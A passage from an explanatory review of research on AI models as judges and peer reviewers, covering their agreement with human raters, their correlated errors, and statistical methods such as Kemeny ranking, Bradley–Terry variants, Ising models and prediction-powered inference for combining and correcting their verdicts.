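The team then grouped the items by how much people had agreed on them. On the 200 commit messages whose reasons people disputed most, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the median, while people had 0.40 with one another. A held-out person reached 0.57, which cut GPT-4's lead from 0.24 to a statistically insignificant 0.06. To deal with the selection problem, He and colleagues split the six raters into two groups of three, using one group's ratings to identify the disputed messages and the other's for the comparison. GPT-4's lead averaged 0.03 over all 20 ways of splitting the raters.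 It kept a small but significant lead of 0.07 in a direct comparison with individual raters, without pooling.

Holding out a person did not remove GPT-4 Turbo's lead on the most disputed code summaries, which was still 0.43 on content for both Java and Python. With only three raters, the team could not split the panel, so they put a person in the judge's place and used the other two raters' disagreement to decide which summaries were disputed. That person also appeared to beat the human raters, by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4 Turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Such a lead is therefore not evidence that the model judges disputed summaries better than people do.

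Comparing human raters with an AI judge only on items where all the humans agree favours the humans, because their agreement there is perfect by definition. When one person was held out and only the other five raters had to agree for a commit message to count as unanimous, the held-out person's alpha fell from 1 to 0.93 for what had changed and to 0.76 for why. GPT-4 still did significantly worse than the held-out person on both.

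Newer judges did not consistently improve on the original study's judge. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat it in at most four of nine comparisons. He et al. also tested two methods that combine several verdicts from GPT-5.4 mini. In CodeVisionary, several agents score an item separately and then negotiate a common score. SE-Jury merges the verdicts of several judging strategies. Both did at least as well as a held-out person on readability, with alphas of 0.52 and 0.46. On the conciseness of code summaries, CodeVisionary did about as well as the held-out person, but SE-Jury's alphas were −0.19 and −0.24, which is worse than chance. Because each method's verdicts all came from the same model, they were likely to share its biases.

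For users who need one number per judge, the team proposes a score called human-ceiling agreement. For each item, let *C* be the average distance between two people's ratings, *D* the judge's average distance from the people, and *R* the average distance of a random scorer that uses each rating as often as people do. Each item gets a weight *w* of *R* − *C*, or 0 if that is negative, and the score is

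Σ*w*(*R* − *D*) / Σ*w*(*R* − *C*).

A random scorer gets about 0, and a judge that is as close to people as they are to each other gets 1. If three people give an item 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale where all ratings are equally common, they are further from each other than from a random scorer, so the item gets no weight. GPT-4 scored 0.87 on the reasons in commit messages, and the open model QwQ-32B scored 0.91. GPT-5.5 scored −0.42 on the conciseness of Java summaries. He and colleagues caution that a score above 1 would not make a judge more accurate than people, because the score only measures closeness to people's ratings.

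### Items that are hard for people and for AI judges

If AI judges struggled with the same items as people, human disagreement would help show where the judges are likely to fail. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,600 news summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Seventeen small open-weight models rated the summaries on the same scale.

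Cong and colleagues fitted a statistical model separately to the human ratings and the AI ratings. It predicts the odds of each score against the next one down:

log(*P*(*c* + 1) / *P*(*c*)) = *q* − *r* − *d* − *t<sub>c</sub>*.

Here *q* is the summary's quality, *r* is the rater's strictness, *d* is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and *t<sub>c</sub>* is the size of the step from score *c* to *c* + 1. They called a summary hard to judge on a criterion if the actual ratings were far from the predicted ones, so a poor summary that everyone marks down counts as easy to judge.

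The human and AI estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but their measures of difficulty correlated at only 0.09. When the team kept only the three experts and the seven largest AI judges, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69 and the one for difficulty stayed at 0.09. Difficulty is hard to measure with so few raters, and noise in the measurements lowers the correlation. But noise would not explain why the groups found different criteria hard. The AI judges found 75 percent of summaries hard to judge for factual consistency, compared with 51 percent for people. For coherence, the figures were 35 percent for the AI judges and 57 percent for people. ("Hard" here means above the group's own median difficulty over all criteria.)

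This supports the earlier suspicion that Kohli's measure of difficulty, how much people disagreed, misses questions that are hard only for AI judges. But an item counts as easy for the AI judges when their ratings fit the model's predictions, so coherence may have counted as easy because they all used the same crude rule.

### Panels of AI peer reviewers

Academic conferences allow a larger comparison because several people review each paper independently before the organisers decide whether to accept it. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025.

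Individually, the models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers as closely as other human reviewers' scores did, and Kimi K3 did best. But the eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

The formula for the effective number of judges shows how these findings can be consistent. If each AI reviewer is as accurate as one person and AI errors are three times as correlated as human errors, eight AI reviewers are worth 2.5 people when the correlation is about 0.41 between AI reviewers and 0.14 between people. This is only an illustration, but 0.41 is close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured on a very different task.

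The panel also missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, even when the researchers pooled all eight reviews. The models agreed more as they read the authors' replies and discussed the paper, but their shared errors remained. Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None of them both made the reviewers' judgments independent again and improved the panel's scores.

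Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that nine AI models acted as the official who makes the final decision on each conference paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2 percent of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8 percent when they read the original human reviews. The human reviews had an advantage because the conference's own officials had read them before deciding.

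AI reviewers also repeat one another in the criticisms they write. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together covered 83.0 percent of the parts of a paper that a human panel had criticised, but made only 46.3 percent of the panel's specific criticisms.

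Shared preferences also make a panel easier to exploit. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. An author could therefore raise a paper's scores across a whole panel without doing new research.

### Publication and student learning

Some researchers have compared AI judges' ratings with outside outcomes, such as publication. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) tested four models on 200 papers already published in leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6 percent of their reviews, ranging from 17.5 percent for the most lenient model to 100 percent for the harshest.

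Published papers can still have serious flaws, so harsh reviews are not necessarily wrong. But the models can't all have applied the right threshold. Hamroun also planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each paper, so the test had a known answer. The models found between 17.0 and 60.5 percent of these flaws, so harshness alone isn't a reliable sign of careful reading.

The most important outcome of teaching is how much the pupils learn. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, gave 16 language models transcripts of mathematics lessons from American primary schools. The models rated seven aspects of the teaching, such as how well the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video. Each teacher also had a value-added score, which estimates how much the teacher's pupils gained in a year after allowing for their earlier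 results and circumstances.

The models agreed with one another considerably more than they agreed with the experts. Their ratings for different aspects of teaching also rose and fell together more than the experts' ratings did, as if every rating reflected a general idea of good teaching. The models' agreement with the value-added scores was weak and often negative, so they tended to give higher ratings to lessons by teachers whose pupils gained less. Models that agreed more with the experts did not agree more with these scores.

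Hardy and Kim then combined the models in two ways. They gave more weight to models that had done well on a test of teaching knowledge, and separately they kept only the ratings on which three models agreed. Neither method made the ratings match pupils' learning better, and both often made the match worse, especially for dealing with mistakes and managing behaviour. If agreement between models were a sign of accuracy, the unanimous ratings should have matched better.

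Averaging the models' judgments reduces random error but not shared bias. If what those judgments have in common is slightly negatively correlated with learning, averaging makes the correlation more negative because it reduces the noise.

These outcome data are very noisy. The comparison is between a transcript of part of one lesson and a value-added score for a whole year of teaching. On the four aspects that the researchers compared with learning, even the experts' ratings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.03 to 0.14 with the value-added scores. Ignoring ties, this means the experts put 52 to 57 percent of pairs in the right order. A judge as good as the experts would therefore also show almost no correlation with learning, so a weak correlation is little evidence against the models. The finding that combining the models did not help is stronger evidence.

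The researchers also estimated that the choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15 percent of the variation in the models' errors, so switching to another judge is unlikely to solve the problem. The estimate for prompts alone is very uncertain, ranging from 0 to 58 percent. The models also tended to err in the same direction on the same lesson. Some of this may come from errors in the teachers' value-added scores, which make every model look wrong in the same direction.

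### When human ratings are a poor standard

Noisy human ratings can make a good judge look bad. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.25 and their errors are independent, the square-root limit described earlier means that a perfect judge would correlate at only 0.50 with one person's ratings, and at 0.87 with the average of nine people's ratings. The nine students who rated code for readability had an alpha of only 0.23, so even an excellent judge would have been hard to distinguish from a weaker one.

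Averaging more people's ratings solves this problem only if they don't share a bias. Suppose that an answer's quality and length are unrelated, and that a large group's average rating depends equally on both. A judge that measured quality perfectly would correlate with that average at 0.71, but a judge with the same bias as the group would correlate at 1, so choosing the judge that agrees more with people would mean choosing the biased one.

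People can also be less careful or less expert than the task requires. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, list low agreement between reviewers and missed errors among the known faults of human peer review. When they compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts, the AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100 percent of pairs. If AI reviews are better, disagreeing with human reviewers is not always a mistake.

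Those rankings also need to be checked against a standard. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) objects that King and Worthington used ChatGPT to compare human reviews with reviews by Claude Opus, because one model may be biased toward text written by another. King and Worthington also asked former journal editors to judge the reviews, but Li argues that the editors had not read the papers closely enough to assess the reviews' scientific depth.

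Authors know their own papers well, but they have an interest in the result. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas et al., 2026) reports a survey of people involved in a conference that added an AI review to the human reviews of every paper. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. However, 49.4 percent agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, while 14.0 percent disagreed.

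The comparison also depends on whether people rate the work before or after seeing the AI judge's findings. According to Newsroom America, the main measure of missed weaknesses in the study by Mueller and colleagues gives AI reviewers no credit for problems that only they noticed. The 45 scientists who assessed reviews of Nature-family papers checked such points individually and found 81.8 percent of them correct. A comparison with the original human reviews would have given the AI reviewers no credit for those points.

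## Trials of aggregation methods on AI judges

Averaging and majority voting assume that all judges are equally good and that their errors are independent. Several teams have tried methods that drop one of these assumptions. None of these methods needs trusted labels to set its weights, so each relies on some other assumption about how the judges' verdicts relate to quality.

### Kemeny's rule when models rank one another

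Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, had six OpenAI and Anthropic models answer the same questions and then rank all six anonymous answers, including their own. (A different Gao team compared judges on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard prompts.) For each question, they merged the six rankings with each of eight rules and compared the results with the models' order on Chatbot Arena. The table gives the average Kendall's tau per question.

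| Questions | Best single judge | Borda | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions written by GPT-4 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| School arithmetic | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Chinese exams | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Hard science (GPQA) | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Following instructions | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Programming | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Creative writing | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

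Kemeny's rule had the highest average tau on six of the eight sets. Dodgson's rule, which counts the swaps needed to make a model beat every rival head to head, was highest on the other two, the general and programming questions. Kemeny's margin over Borda ranged from 0.014 to 0.086 and averaged 0.055. With six models, one reversed pair changes tau by 0.133, so Kemeny's rule got about two-fifths of a pair more right per question. The gain is small, but on four of the sets the panel beat its best member under Kemeny's rule and did not under Borda.

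Some of Kemeny's lead over Borda may have little to do with the rule itself. The team also tested "Kendall aggregation", which they say is the same as Kemeny's rule when every ranking is complete. It scored 0.028 lower than Kemeny's rule on average, which is half of Kemeny's lead over Borda. The two differ when a judge leaves out a model, because Kendall aggregation discards that judge's whole ranking while Kemeny's rule uses the pairs it contains. Three of the other rules should give Borda's order on complete rankings, apart from ties, yet their averages differed by up to 0.042. Six judges can easily split three to three, so how a method handles ties and missing models may matter about as much as the choice of rule.

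The study also doesn't show which rule makes the better leaderboard. To rank the models over a whole set of questions, Gao and colleagues averaged each model's position in the Kemeny orders, which amounts to using Borda's rule across questions. They compared the result with a ranking by accuracy, but not with a ranking that used Borda's rule throughout.

They concluded that Kemeny's rule greatly reduces the effect of models favouring themselves. But on a set of mathematics questions, first place depended on whether self-rankings were included. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o led Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they were, with an average position of 2.25 to Claude's 2.37, but Claude led by 2.33 to GPT-4o's 2.51 when they were left out.

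### Giving each judge its own sensitivity

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model assumes that all judges are equally good at telling a strong answer from a weak one. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, gave each judge its own value σ, so that the judge prefers answer *i* to answer *j* with probability

*s<sub>i</sub>*<sup>1/σ</sup> / (*s<sub>i</sub>*<sup>1/σ</sup> + *s<sub>j</sub>*<sup>1/σ</sup>).

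If two answers have strengths 3 and 1, a judge with a σ of 1 prefers the stronger one 75 percent of the time, as in the ordinary model. A more discerning judge, with a σ of 0.5, prefers it 90 percent of the time, and a less discerning one, with a σ of 2, only 63 percent.

The method fits the strengths and the σ values together to the probabilities that the judges give for each pair. If a judge's preferences are circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), no set of strengths can match them. The fit then gives that judge a large σ, which predicts probabilities close to 50% and reduces the judge's influence on the strengths.

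The main trial used eight small open models, with three to nine billion parameters each, to compare 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. These are the rank correlations with human scores, averaged over four criteria:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 0.452 |
| Bradley–Terry, same σ for all judges | 0.494 |
| Bradley–Terry, one σ per judge | 0.505 |
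| Best single judge (Gemma 2 9B) | 0.504 |

Separate σ values therefore improved on the ordinary model by only 0.011, and the panel only matched its best member. On a set of chatbot replies, the gain over the ordinary model was 0.013. Qian and colleagues tested whether their gains over averaging were statistically significant, but not their gains over the ordinary model.

The larger improvement, from 0.452 to 0.494, probably comes from correcting for the order in which the judge saw the two summaries, which the team describes doing only for the Bradley–Terry methods. The Bradley–Terry model itself can't be the cause, because every summary was compared with every other, and fitting strengths then gives the same ranking as averaging. If the correction is the cause, anyone who averages probabilities could get the same improvement by showing the judge each pair in both orders.

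The fitted sensitivities measure consistency more than accuracy. Across the eight judges, sensitivity (1/σ) correlated at 0.90 with freedom from circular preferences and at 0.72 with how well each judge matched the human scores. A judge that always prefers the longer answer has no circular preferences, so the method would treat it as reliable. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without labels, nobody can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

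### Judges with different tastes

Judges may also disagree because they value different things, and a single σ per judge can't represent that. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, added a second term to the model. In its simplest form, the logarithm of the odds that judge *k* prefers answer *i* to answer *j* is

*γ<sub>k</sub>*(*μ<sub>i</sub>* − *μ<sub>j</sub>*) + *u<sub>k</sub>*(*v<sub>i</sub>* − *v<sub>j</sub>*).

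Here *μ* is an answer's consensus score and *γ* is the judge's sensitivity to it. The score *v* measures another trait of the answer, such as its polish, and *u* is how much more or less the judge likes that trait than the rest of the panel does.

In one example, an expert programmer and two general judges compare three programs. One is correct but terse, one is polished but has a fatal bug, and one is incomplete. The expert prefers the correct program to the buggy one, and the general judges prefer the reverse. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model puts the buggy program first, and more comparisons only increase the model's confidence in that ranking. The new model's consensus also puts the buggy program first, because it is defined as the average of the judges' fitted scores. But the new model also gives a separate ranking for the expert, so a user can see the disagreement and look into it.

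In a simulation with known answers, six judges were reliable on mathematics and three on coding. The method recovered the right order in 48 of 50 runs. A model with one sensitivity per judge did so in 35 runs, and the ordinary model in none.

On real data, Yu and colleagues tested how well the model predicted comparisons they had held back. It predicted 65 percent correctly on Chatbot Arena, compared with 58 percent for the model with only sensitivities. The figures were 76 and 70 percent on MT-Bench, 70 and 62 on UltraFeedback, and 62 and 61 on the researchers' own dataset. But the test measures how well the model predicts the judges' verdicts, not whether those verdicts are right. If a judge likes long answers, a model that accounts for this preference will predict the judge's choices better, whether or not the long answers are good.

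Another test added a biased source that always favoured the same group of models and supplied about as many comparisons as all the other judges together. The method's new ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with its original one on UltraFeedback, 0.23 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on Chatbot Arena. The simpler methods did worse on all three, with correlations from −0.27 to 0.06, and every method reversed much of its ranking on the fourth dataset. The extra term therefore gives some protection against one large biased source, but the consensus can still change almost completely.

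### Judges that fail outright

Some judges occasionally return meaningless scores. For example, a program that can't read a judge's reply may record a zero for every criterion. Acharya and colleagues found that an average of 0.6 percent of replies were unreadable on one dataset and 3.4 percent on another, where the smallest judge's rate was 33 percent.

Their method, RoPoLL, keeps the panel but replaces the average with the geometric median. If judge *i* gives an answer the list of scores *y<sub>i</sub>*, one score per criterion, the geometric median is the point *z* that minimises the total distance

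Σ‖*z* − *y<sub>i</sub>*‖.

With one criterion, this method gives the ordinary median. If three judges give 4, 4 and 0, the average is 2.7 but the median is 4. With several criteria, each judge pulls the result towards its own scores with the same force however far away they are, so an outlier can't move the result far. The method can also detect odd combinations of scores. If an answer deserves 2.5 on both of two criteria, a judge that gives it 0 and 5 looks plausible on each criterion alone, but its pair of scores is far from the other judges' pairs.

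The team formed panels of three from 13 open models and compared their scores with human ratings of 1,000 answers on five criteria. They then replaced 30 percent of the judges' score lists with random mixtures of the lowest and highest marks. On one panel, the plain average then had a typical error of about 1.45 points, and RoPoLL's was 1.18, or 19 percent lower. Without these replacements, RoPoLL's error across all the panels and datasets was up to 6.4 percent higher than the plain average's, and the median increase was 0.9 percent.

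RoPoLL's gains therefore depend on how often judges fail in practice and whether the user can catch the failures another way. A program that can't read a judge's reply can ask the judge again instead of recording zeros. In the most dramatic test, where scores were supposed to run from 0 to 4, averaging the judges' scores gave an error of 4,951 and RoPoLL gave an error of 9.2. Checking that each score lies on the scale would remove many of the wild scores that caused these errors.

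RoPoLL can also make a shared bias worse. When most judges share a bias, the fair judge is the outlier, and RoPoLL reduces its influence. Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10, and two of three judges add a point because it is long. The average of 7, 7 and 6 is 6.7, while the median is 7. Acharya and colleagues' guarantee covers panels on which fewer than half of the judges' scores are corrupt and the rest are unbiased.

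### Modelling the links between judges

Balasubramanian and colleagues drop the assumption that errors are independent. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. Let *J<sub>k</sub>* be 1 if judge *k* passes an answer and 0 if it fails it. For answers with a given true label, the probability of a particular set of votes is proportional to

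exp(Σ *h<sub>k</sub>J<sub>k</sub>* + Σ *W<sub>jk</sub>J<sub>j</sub>J<sub>k</sub>*),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of judges. The value *h<sub>k</sub>* sets how readily judge *k* passes answers with that label. The coupling *W<sub>jk</sub>* is positive if judges *j* and *k* tend to pass the same answers and negative if they tend not to. If all the couplings are zero, the judges are independent.

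The best rule is a weighted vote when the couplings are the same for good and bad answers, but its weights and threshold differ from those for independent judges. If the couplings differ between good and bad answers, the rule also needs terms for pairs of judges, because agreement between two judges is then itself evidence about the answer's quality.

### A confident mistake with three judges

An example from the paper shows how assuming independence can go wrong even when the analyst knows each judge's pass rates exactly. Half of the answers are good, and the three judges behave as follows:

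| Judge | Passes good answers | Passes bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 92% |
| 2 | 38% | 3% |
| 3 | 25% | 98% |

Judges 1 and 3 mostly vote the wrong way, but an analyst who knows this can still learn from their votes. Suppose judge 1 fails an answer and judges 2 and 3 pass it. Judge 1's vote is 8.5 times as likely for a good answer as for a bad one, judge 2's is 13.8 times as likely, and judge 3's is 0.26 times as likely. If the judges were independent, multiplying these numbers would give odds of about 30 to 1 that the answer is good, or a probability of 97 percent.

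The true probability that the answer is good is 3.8 percent. Judges 2 and 3 have a strongly negative coupling, so they almost never pass the same answer. If they were independent, they would both pass about 10 percent of good answers, but they both pass only 0.03 percent. This set of votes occurs for 0.48 percent of bad answers and 0.019 percent of good ones, so a bad answer is 25 times as likely to receive it.

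The example is extreme, and these votes occur on only about one answer in 400. Across all eight possible sets of votes, the rule that assumes independence is right 84 percent of the time, and the best possible rule is right 86 percent of the time. A method can therefore be badly overconfident on particular answers and still lose little accuracy overall.

The loss can be larger on big panels. Suppose judges vote almost as a block on good answers, so that 90 percent of them vote to pass on 70 percent of good answers, and only 10 percent do on the rest. On bad answers they vote independently, and 30 percent vote to pass. Each judge is then right about two-thirds of the time. A rule that assumes independence classifies an answer with a 10 percent pass rate as bad, so it gets 30 percent of good answers wrong however large the panel is. A rule that accounts for how the judges vote classifies those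 answers as good, because a bad answer would get a pass rate of about 30 percent. One of the paper's theorems describes panels of this kind.

### Results on three real tasks

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method with ten judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether an online comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was correct. The researchers fitted the models without labels and used labels only to measure accuracy:

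| Percentage right | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.4 | 69.5 | 56.1 |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82.0 | 69.4 | 73.7 |
| Ising, same couplings for both labels | 89.9 | 78.0 | 80.6 |
| Ising, separate couplings for each label | 91.2 | 79.2 | 80.1 |

The better Ising model beat the weighted vote by 7 to 10 points on each task, the largest gains of any method here on real, undamaged verdicts. The comparison includes only other ways of combining votes, so it doesn't show whether the panel beat its best single judge.

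Most of the gain came from allowing couplings at all. Giving each label its own couplings raised accuracy by 1.3 points on relevance and 1.2 on toxicity, but slightly lowered it on summaries.

The fitted couplings between judges also depend on the task. On summaries, the average coupling was 0.32 between Anthropic's judges and 0.11 between judges from different companies. On relevance, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. Choosing judges from different companies would therefore reduce overlap more on summaries than on relevance.

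Like Dawid and Skene's method, the Ising model sorts the answers into two groups by whatever hidden property best explains the votes. The groups matched the quality labels fairly well on these three tasks, but a user without labels would have to assume that the property is quality and decide which group holds the good answers.

### Separating quality from length

CARE, a 2026 method, tries to account for biases that judges share. It treats each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's quality, other hidden factors that influence several judges, such as verbosity and formality, and the judge's own noise. It then estimates from the pattern of scores how strongly each part affects each judge's score. The paper reports that the method reduces error by up to 25 percent.

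This can work only if judges respond to quality and to the other features in different proportions. If every judge gave them the same relative weight, the two would always appear in the same mixture and no calculation could separate them. Suppose instead that quality and length are unrelated, and that four judges respond to them like this:

| Judges | Response to quality | Response to length |
|---|---|---|
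| 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.6 | 0 |

If quality and length each have a variance of 1, the covariance between two judges' scores is the product of their responses to quality plus the product of their responses to length. This covariance is 0.72 for judges 1 and 2 and 0.36 for every other pair. The difference shows that judges 1 and 2 share something that the others don't, so an analyst could rely more on judges 3 and 4.

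But the covariances would be the same if we swapped the two column headings. In that case, all four judges respond to length, and only judges 1 and 2 also respond to quality. The analyst should then do almost the opposite and look at how much *higher* judges 1 and 2 score an answer than judges 3 and 4 do. The analyst can tell from the scores that there are two hidden factors, but not which one is quality.

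When nearly every judge shares a bias, which is the case that matters most here, the factor that influences the most judges may be that bias rather than quality. Assuming that this factor is quality is sensible if each judge has its own quirks. An analyst can check whether a factor follows length, because length is easy to measure, but can't check for a bias that nobody has thought of.

### Whether the gains contradict Kohli

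Kohli found that weighting the votes of nine judges recovered little of what they lost through correlated errors. At first sight this conflicts with the results for the Ising model and CARE. Part of the difference is in how the studies report gains. Kohli measured how much of the gap to an ideal independent panel each method closed, while CARE reports the reduction in error. If we express Kohli's correlation weighting and the Ising model with separate couplings as reductions in a majority vote's errors, they compare as follows:

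| Method and data | Error of majority vote | Error of method | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 28.0% | 27.6% | −1% |
| Kohli, SNLI | 22.3% | 21.6% | −3% |
| Kohli, AlphaNLI | 11.3% | 13.8% | +22% |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 7.3% | 5.9% | −19% |
| Ising, relevance | 19.6% | 8.8% | −55% |
| Ising, toxicity | 30.5% | 20.8% | −32% |
| Ising, summaries | 43.9% | 19.9% | −55% |

"Up to 25 percent" and "recovered little" can describe similar results. Kohli's best result is not far from CARE's maximum of 25 percent. Cutting the majority vote's errors on MNLI by 25 percent would raise accuracy from 72 to 79 percent, still far below the 94 percent predicted for independent judges.

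Both studies also found that methods that assume the judges are independent changed accuracy only slightly. In Kohli's study, Dawid and Skene's method changed it by between −1.3 and +0.8 points. The independent weighted vote that Balasubramanian and colleagues used changed it by +1.6 points on relevance and −0.1 points on toxicity.

The Ising model's gains may have been large partly because its three tasks were yes-or-no decisions, where judges may all be too lenient or too strict. A majority vote was right on only 56 percent of the summaries, although about half of the summaries were correct, so the judges probably passed too many or too few. A method that moves the pass mark can correct such errors, even though they look strongly correlated.

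Suppose half of the answers are good, and each of ten judges passes every good answer and 60 percent of the bad ones, so each judge is right 70 percent of the time. If the judges make their mistakes independently, requiring more than half of them to pass an answer gives an accuracy of 68 percent, and requiring all ten gives 99.7 percent. If the same bad answers fool all ten judges, the accuracy is 70 percent no matter how many of them must pass an answer.

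On RewardBench, a judge has to choose between two answers, so it can't be too lenient or too strict in this sense. The explanation fits MNLI less well. Kohli's judges chose "contradiction" too often, the sort of tendency that Dawid and Skene's method can correct, yet the method lowered accuracy there. Differences in the data and in how the methods estimate the links between judges may matter too. Kohli set the weights for MNLI using 800 items, while the Ising models had up to 3,000 for toxicity. Fitting the Ising model to Kohli's verdicts would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

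Even the best possible method that uses only votes would leave some errors uncorrected, because it must treat identical sets of votes the same way. For example, Kohli's nine judges were unanimously wrong on some MNLI items, and such a method could not distinguish these from items on which the judges unanimously chose the same label and were right.

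## Checking a consensus against a few trusted labels

Checking a random sample of a panel's verdicts by hand can reveal errors that all the judges share. If a panel is unanimously wrong on 90 of 1,000 answers, a sample of 100 will contain about nine of those errors. Labels can also settle the rankings that Vossler and colleagues proved cannot be determined without them.

### Subtracting the judges' average error

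A panel's average verdict over thousands of answers is precise but may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses a few trusted labels to measure the bias and subtracts it.

Suppose a panel marks 10,000 of a model's answers and passes 80 percent of them. People label another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and the panel marks those too:

| | Panel passes | Panel fails | Total |
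|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 136 | 4 | 140 |
| People fail | 28 | 32 | 60 |

The panel passed 164 of these answers and people passed 140, so the panel's pass rate was 12 points too high. Subtracting 12 from 80 gives a corrected pass rate of 68 percent.

With *N* unlabelled and *n* labelled answers, the variance of the corrected rate is

Var(verdict)/*N* + Var(verdict − label)/*n*.

Here the variance is 0.16/10,000 + 0.146/200, or 0.00074, which gives a 95 percent interval of 68 ± 5.3. The 200 labels alone would have given 70 ± 6.4, and the panel alone 80 ± 0.8, a narrow interval around the wrong number. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the labelled answers, so more panel verdicts would barely reduce it.

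A refined version gives the panel's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well they predict the labels. In this example the best weight is 0.70 and the estimate is 68.6 ± 5.1, which is as precise as an estimate from about 310 labels without a panel. If the verdicts don't help predict the labels, the weight falls to about zero and the estimate uses almost only the labels.

The labelled answers have to be a random sample. If people label only the answers on which the judges disagreed, they will miss the errors that all the judges made.

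To rank models, the user has to measure the panel's error for each model separately. Suppose the panel passes 83 percent of a second model's answers, including 20 percent that should have failed, and wrongly fails another 2 percent. The second model's corrected pass rate is 65 percent, which puts the first model ahead by 3 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The user would need about 1,600 labels per model for a lead of that size to be statistically significant.

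### From scores to possible ranks

In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) turn this kind of uncertainty into a set of possible ranks for each model. They combine many pairwise verdicts by an AI judge with a smaller number by people to get a corrected estimate of each model's win rate, the probability that people prefer its answer to that of another model picked at random.

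The method then compares the models in pairs. It treats one model as clearly better than another if its win rate is higher by more than a certain number of standard errors. That number is the square root of a chi-squared quantile, which grows with the number of models. At 95 percent confidence, it is 3.08 for four models and 4.59 for twelve, whereas comparing two models chosen in advance would take only 1.96. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better. Its worst possible rank is the number of models minus the number that are clearly worse.

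For example, take four models and a standard error of 0.03 for every gap, so that a gap must exceed 0.092:

| Model | Win rate | Clearly better models | Clearly worse models | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.60 | none | Y, Z | 1–2 |
| X | 0.54 | none | Z | 1–3 |
| Y | 0.48 | W | Z | 2–3 |
| Z | 0.38 | W, X, Y | none | 4 |

With enough data, there is at least a 95 percent chance that all the sets contain the true ranks at once. This holds no matter how biased the judge is, because the human verdicts correct for the bias, but a worse judge makes the sets wider.

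Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on 12 models from Chatbot Arena. In each of 1,000 trials they drew 6,336 comparisons, and the method could use the human votes on only 990 of them. When GPT-4 was the only judge, the sets of possible ranks were narrow, but the most likely rank differed from the one based on all 6,336 human votes for seven of the 12 models, including the top two. Adding the 990 human votes reduced the number of models with a different rank to three.

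Adding verdicts from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus to the 990 votes also gave a better balance of width and accuracy than the votes alone, but adding GPT-3.5's verdicts did not. "Accuracy" here means matching the preferences of Chatbot Arena's visitors.

Even large leaderboards can leave ranks very uncertain. On the October 2026 mathematics leaderboard of Arena, a public voting site, the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29 (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*).

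Such sites pick some pairs of models more often than others, perhaps because the models are new or closely ranked. This breaks the earlier method's assumption of random sampling. Sargent and colleagues correct for this by dividing each vote by the probability that the site would pick that pair. If it picks one pair 10 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time, each vote on the second counts ten times as much. Their method also gives the AI judge a separate weight for each pair of models, since a judge may predict human votes well for some pairs and badly for others.

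In their simulations, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53 percent without losing precision. But they proved that, with an imperfect judge, the usual statistical guarantees fail unless a site keeps choosing some pairs at random and asking people about them.

### How many labels the judges can save

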